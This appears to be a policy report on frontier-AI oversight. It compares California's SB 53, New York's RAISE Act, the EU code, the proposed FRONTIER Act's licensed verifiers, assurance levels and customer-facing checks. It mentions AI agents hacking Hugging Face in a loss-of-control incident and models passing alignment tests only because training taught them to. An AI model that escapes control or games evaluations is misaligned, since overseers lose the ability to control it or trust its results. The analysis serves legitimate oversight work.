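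New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor objected that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", then agreed changes with the legislature and signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce them.

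The December version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That summary may no longer be accurate, because the amendment replaced much of the act's text with that of California's law, which requires no such audit. Several of New York's original provisions survived, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

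The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance another way. The safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

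Companies that sign the code send their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where this would help to assess or reduce the risk. The code goes further than California's law in generally expecting independent outsiders to help evaluate a model. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

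| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |
| The public sees | Frameworks and transparency reports | The same | Summaries, where useful for managing risk |
| Only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Similar material | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
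| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff protection | For safety staff, with an anonymous internal channel | The state's general whistleblower law | A ban on retaliation, and EU whistleblower law |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

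AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports the New York fines and says that private citizens cannot sue under the act. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes, so California's fine is a weak deterrent unless the state can count many violations. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

### The first year of enforcement

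SB 53's first serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the attack did not meet the act's threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because the act counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

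A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on the act from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concludes that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is right, OpenAI could be fined for breaking its own commitment.

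SB 53 holds companies to their own safety frameworks, which is its strength but also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises to act "if deemed necessary", a phrase that Stelling and colleagues found in Google DeepMind's framework, can hardly break that promise. Critics who expect such laws to produce paperwork without safety have a point, because a company could pass an inspection by following a weak framework.

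California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also used older powers. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, as his office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The accusations include deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

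Deception and public nuisance are much older legal grounds than SB 53 and don't depend on its definition of an incident. The lawsuit could also bring out internal records that no disclosure law requires OpenAI to publish. But lawsuits take years and begin after the harm, so they can't replace checks before a release.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force solely to challenge them in court, and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase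 State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

Even if Butler is right, lawsuits and lost funding can discourage states. In May Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress could override state laws more directly. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their next bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no time limit and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The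 sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets.

SB 53's staff protections fall outside those three areas and might survive. That matters because the FRONTIER Act has none, although the June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a part on whistleblowers.

On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. California could then keep its staff protections, but the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would replace its 15-day one. If a state required more detailed reports but allowed more time to write them, somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

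The FRONTIER Act is not law. It was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control the House, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act's supporters are already rewriting it to protect stronger state rules.

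### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The bill tries to solve the paperwork problem by requiring two kinds of outside check. Companies with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending would also hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

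The Commerce Department would license these verifiers. Each assessment would work like this:

1. The company gives the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier has to report any important limit on what it could see.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and the department at the same time.
3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any weaknesses. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
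4. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, with reasons for the cuts. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have joined the scheme, can ask the department to review a cut.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

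The bill would remove some of the weaknesses in METR's arrangements with companies. In METR's spring assessment, a company could see a private report and withdraw without telling anyone. Under the bill, officials would receive the report at the same time as the company. Trade secrets would justify redacting the public version but not withholding evidence from the verifier or the department. British MPs are still asking Anthropic for that kind of confidential access to METR's work.

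The bill is also stricter than SB 53 about incidents, since it counts a loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The bill would also bar companies from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in a transparency report, which could cover even a literally true statement. But that rule would not apply to separate risk reports, such as the one in which Anthropic described its research acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2".

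#### Choosing and judging the verifier

Each company would choose its own verifier, presumably at its own expense. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this system, argues that competition will improve verifiers' methods faster than Congress can write rules. Verifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient, since nothing in the bill stops a company from replacing a strict verifier with a gentler one.

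The department could write a rule against this. It could also order a second assessment to check the first, and it would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. These safeguards depend on officials who know enough to recognise a bad assessment. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe. Without immunity, few organisations would be willing to act as verifiers, because a claim could be many times larger than everything they own.

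The standard is an even bigger difficulty, because a verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits but might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes easily, but at 1 in 20 the expected loss is $500 billion and it fails. The result depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows how to measure.

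#### Costs and delay

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry objection to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. A common worry is that smaller companies can't afford the audits that their rich rivals can. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter replies that the bill covers only a handful of companies with very large investments.

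That reply is mostly convincing. A company just above the lower threshold might earn only $17 million a year, so a $3 million audit would take 18% of its revenue. But it would also be spending more than $300 million a year on AI, so the audit would add less than 1% to that spending. A company at the higher threshold earns almost $1.7 billion a year, so even a $30 million assessment would cost less than 2% of its revenue.

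The system would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, licensing rules would be due that autumn. If the department licensed the first verifier in December 2027, companies would have until December 2028 to hire one, by which time the models that prompted the bill would be out of date.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from a few days of testing to years of monitoring, so a company could advertise a shallow one as proof of safety. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving more confidence than the one below.

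At AAL-1, the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but they would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and an auditor at AAL-4 could rule out serious deception.

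Suppose a company claims that its model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons. An auditor at AAL-1 might run tests on the model and read the company's own results. At AAL-2, the auditor might also look for tests the company had dropped, interview the staff who ran them, and check whether employees were using a version without filters. At AAL-4, the auditor would need evidence the company could not have faked or hidden, perhaps including records from the chips.

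Deeper audits should generally take longer. METR's six-day visit to OpenAI covered one incident, while its 11-week study at Anthropic covered the company's research more broadly and so came closer to AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues don't think one long visit is enough at any level, because a company can change a model the following week. They want periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as management, new reviews after major releases or accidents, and automatic monitoring of the live service. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change.

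Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general because companies and auditors already know how to do it. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon because those companies' models are the most dangerous, and checking a finished product misses dangers that arise inside the company before release. Requiring AAL-4 now would produce either no audits or audits in name only.

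Under this proposal, auditors would also look for errors that harm users, leaks of users' data, and harms such as addiction to AI. It therefore covers some of the quality problems that the safety laws leave out, but it doesn't cover billing.

More access increases the danger of leaks, and METR's near misses show that the danger is real. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. The FRONTIER Act would let companies ban compliance auditors from taking notes or copies. These precautions protect secrets, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

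Independent auditors may be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. *Trust but Verify* lists career moves that show how small the field is. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

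### Checks inside the company

Internal auditors avoid the problem of leaks because they already work for the company. They check other employees' work and report to the board instead of to the managers they are checking. They could run the kind of regular checks that might have shortened the gap in Anthropic's safety filters.

Under the EU's code, companies should make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate. The FRONTIER Act would have an outside auditor examine a company's internal controls and check whether the senior staff in charge of them have real authority.

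An internal auditor's findings do little to build public trust if the board keeps them secret. Internal auditors may also own shares in the company and hope for promotion. Their work would be more useful to outsiders if external auditors could read every internal report, including those managers had rejected. The external auditors could then spend their limited time on problems the company already knew about but had not fixed.

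Internal deployment needs this kind of check most, because no customer can notice a fault. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks, but the company writes them and only officials read them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, and its licensed verifiers would also check internal use.

None of this would tell the public what happened with a particular model. When a company releases a model, it could also publish the date when staff began using it widely, the tests it had finished by then, and any safeguards it had switched off. OpenAI has already disclosed that outsiders finished testing one model only after broad internal use, so companies can disclose this kind of information. Publishing the dates before release could help competitors and thieves by revealing that the model exists.

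### Whether there is enough evidence to audit

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that enthusiasm for audits exceeds what the science can yet support. Cotra focuses on the danger that humans lose control of AI. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to test it. Companies' claims about this danger are too vague to prove or disprove, no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape control. A model can do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass such tests.

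Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should first produce much more evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and testing them as scientists would. They should also publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust that every difficult judgement was correct.

Cotra sees three benefits to publication. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, which are hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists who do not profit from faster development could help set standards. And the public could tell good evaluators from those who are too friendly to the companies.

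Brundage and colleagues argue that many relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and require experts to interpret them. Their solution is an auditor who sees these details and publishes a reliable conclusion. Cotra considers publishing a conclusion without its evidence to be part of the problem. They differ partly in emphasis, since Cotra accepts some redactions and Brundage and colleagues want published reports to include the auditor's reasoning.

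METR's reviews of Anthropic support each side on different claims. Anthropic's statement that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research was precise enough for METR to check against the private report, as Brundage and colleagues intend. The claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe was much harder to check. METR accepted the claim but rejected most of Anthropic's argument for it, which a verdict of "confirmed" would have hidden.

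Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether its filters were switched on. They should not wait for a mature science of AI risk to do this. Cotra's argument applies more strongly to judging whether the overall risk is acceptable, which the FRONTIER Act would ask verifiers to do every six months.

Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding methods for training stronger models than for withholding safety methods. Spreading the training methods could increase the danger. Cotra wants competitors to copy one another's safety methods, so a company that hides those is protecting its lead at the public's expense. When results reveal both kinds of method, an auditor could decide which parts to publish, as long as the company did not have the final word.

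### Proposals that would help customers

Little in these laws would have helped the programmers who struggled with Claude Code in March. A California transparency report must include a model's release date and intended uses, but need not include error rates, changes to default effort or how the company counts tokens. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to publish a new report only after a change big enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Serving a compressed model or lowering the default effort would rarely qualify.

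General consumer law bans deceptive selling, so a company that advertised one model and secretly served another could face a lawsuit. But customers would first have to discover the switch. Four changes to the products would make that easier.

#### Change logs and fixed versions

A useful change log would list every change that could affect an answer, including changes to system prompts, default effort, safety filters and the software that runs the model, with the time of each change and the products affected. On 26 March, Anthropic could have logged that it had changed how Claude Code handles old reasoning in idle sessions, even though it did not yet know about the memory bug. Users whose problems began that day would then have known which change to check.

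With a fixed version, the company goes further and promises that a dated name will always refer to the same weights, tokenizer, default settings and added instructions, and that it will give notice before retiring the version. A toxicology laboratory could then test a version once and rely on it for months.

Keeping old versions running uses chips that the company could use for newer models, and this is hardest for small developers. Promising not to change a version can also conflict with safety. If somebody finds a way to get biological weapons advice from a model, the company should not have to leave the flaw open until it retires the version. It could exempt urgent safety fixes from the promise but still log each one, without describing the flaw.

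#### Published quality measurements

A company could run the same set of tasks on its live service every week and publish the results. The set would have to be large to detect small declines. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of the tasks, and a change lowers this to 77%. A tester would need about 2,900 tasks before the change and a different 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% false alarm rate. At $2 per task, the comparison would cost under $12,000. Using the same tasks both times would usually reduce the number needed.

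A company could improve its score by training on the tasks or by using extra computing power when it recognises the test. An outside group, perhaps funded by large customers, could reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret, replacing them often and sending them from ordinary accounts. The published scores would still be a poor measure of performance on unusual work. For example, a test of short, continuous tasks would have missed Claude Code's memory bug.

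#### Token receipts

A token receipt would list the model version, the effort level, any filter that intervened, and the separate counts of input, reasoning and visible output tokens. The company would sign each receipt electronically so that it could not change the numbers later. Customers could add up their receipts and compare them with the bill.

A signed receipt can still contain a false count. To check counts of hidden reasoning, an auditor would have to pick receipts at random and inspect the reasoning behind them, either by rerunning the requests or by using proofs of inference, if those come to require little enough computation. If a company padded 2% of its bills, an auditor who checked 150 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one padded bill. To protect users' privacy, the auditor could sample only customers who had agreed.

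### Comparing the proposals

The table shows what each proposal would give outsiders, and what it would leave out.

| Proposal | Who sees the evidence | Who picks and pays the checker | What follows a failure | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public sees frameworks and reports; officials see incidents | State officials do the checking; California requires no outside auditor | Fines | Incidents below the threshold, and redacted text |
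| EU code | Mostly the EU's AI Office | The company picks and pays evaluators | Large fines under the AI Act | Most of the full reports |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The verifier and federal officials; the public gets a redacted report | The company, from a licensed list | A plan to fix the fault, fines of up to $1 million a day, or suspension of the model | Anything the company hides from the verifier |
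| AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits | The auditor; the public gets a summary | Usually the company | A critical report, with no penalty unless a law adds one | Careful deception |
| Internal audit | The board and managers | The company | Whatever the board decides | Almost everything, for outsiders |
| Publishing evidence first | Anyone | Evaluators and companies agree terms | Criticism from other scientists | Redacted secrets |
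| Change logs and fixed versions | Customers | Customers check for themselves | Complaints, cancellations or a lawsuit | Effects the company has not noticed |
| Quality measurements | Customers | The company, or a group of customers | Refunds, if the contract allows them | Performance on other kinds of work |
| Token receipts | Each customer; an auditor sees samples of reasoning | Open to negotiation | A corrected bill | Whether the reasoning was necessary |

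In many of these arrangements, companies choose or pay their own auditors. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies. The FRONTIER Act would already charge developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so it would need only a larger fee and a different way of choosing the verifier. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would cost Anthropic about $34 million a year at its third-quarter rate of sales, while a company with $20 million of revenue would pay only $10,000. Auditors would no longer have to please the companies they audit, but they would depend on the government, so the law would have to protect their funding from officials who wanted a favoured company to pass.
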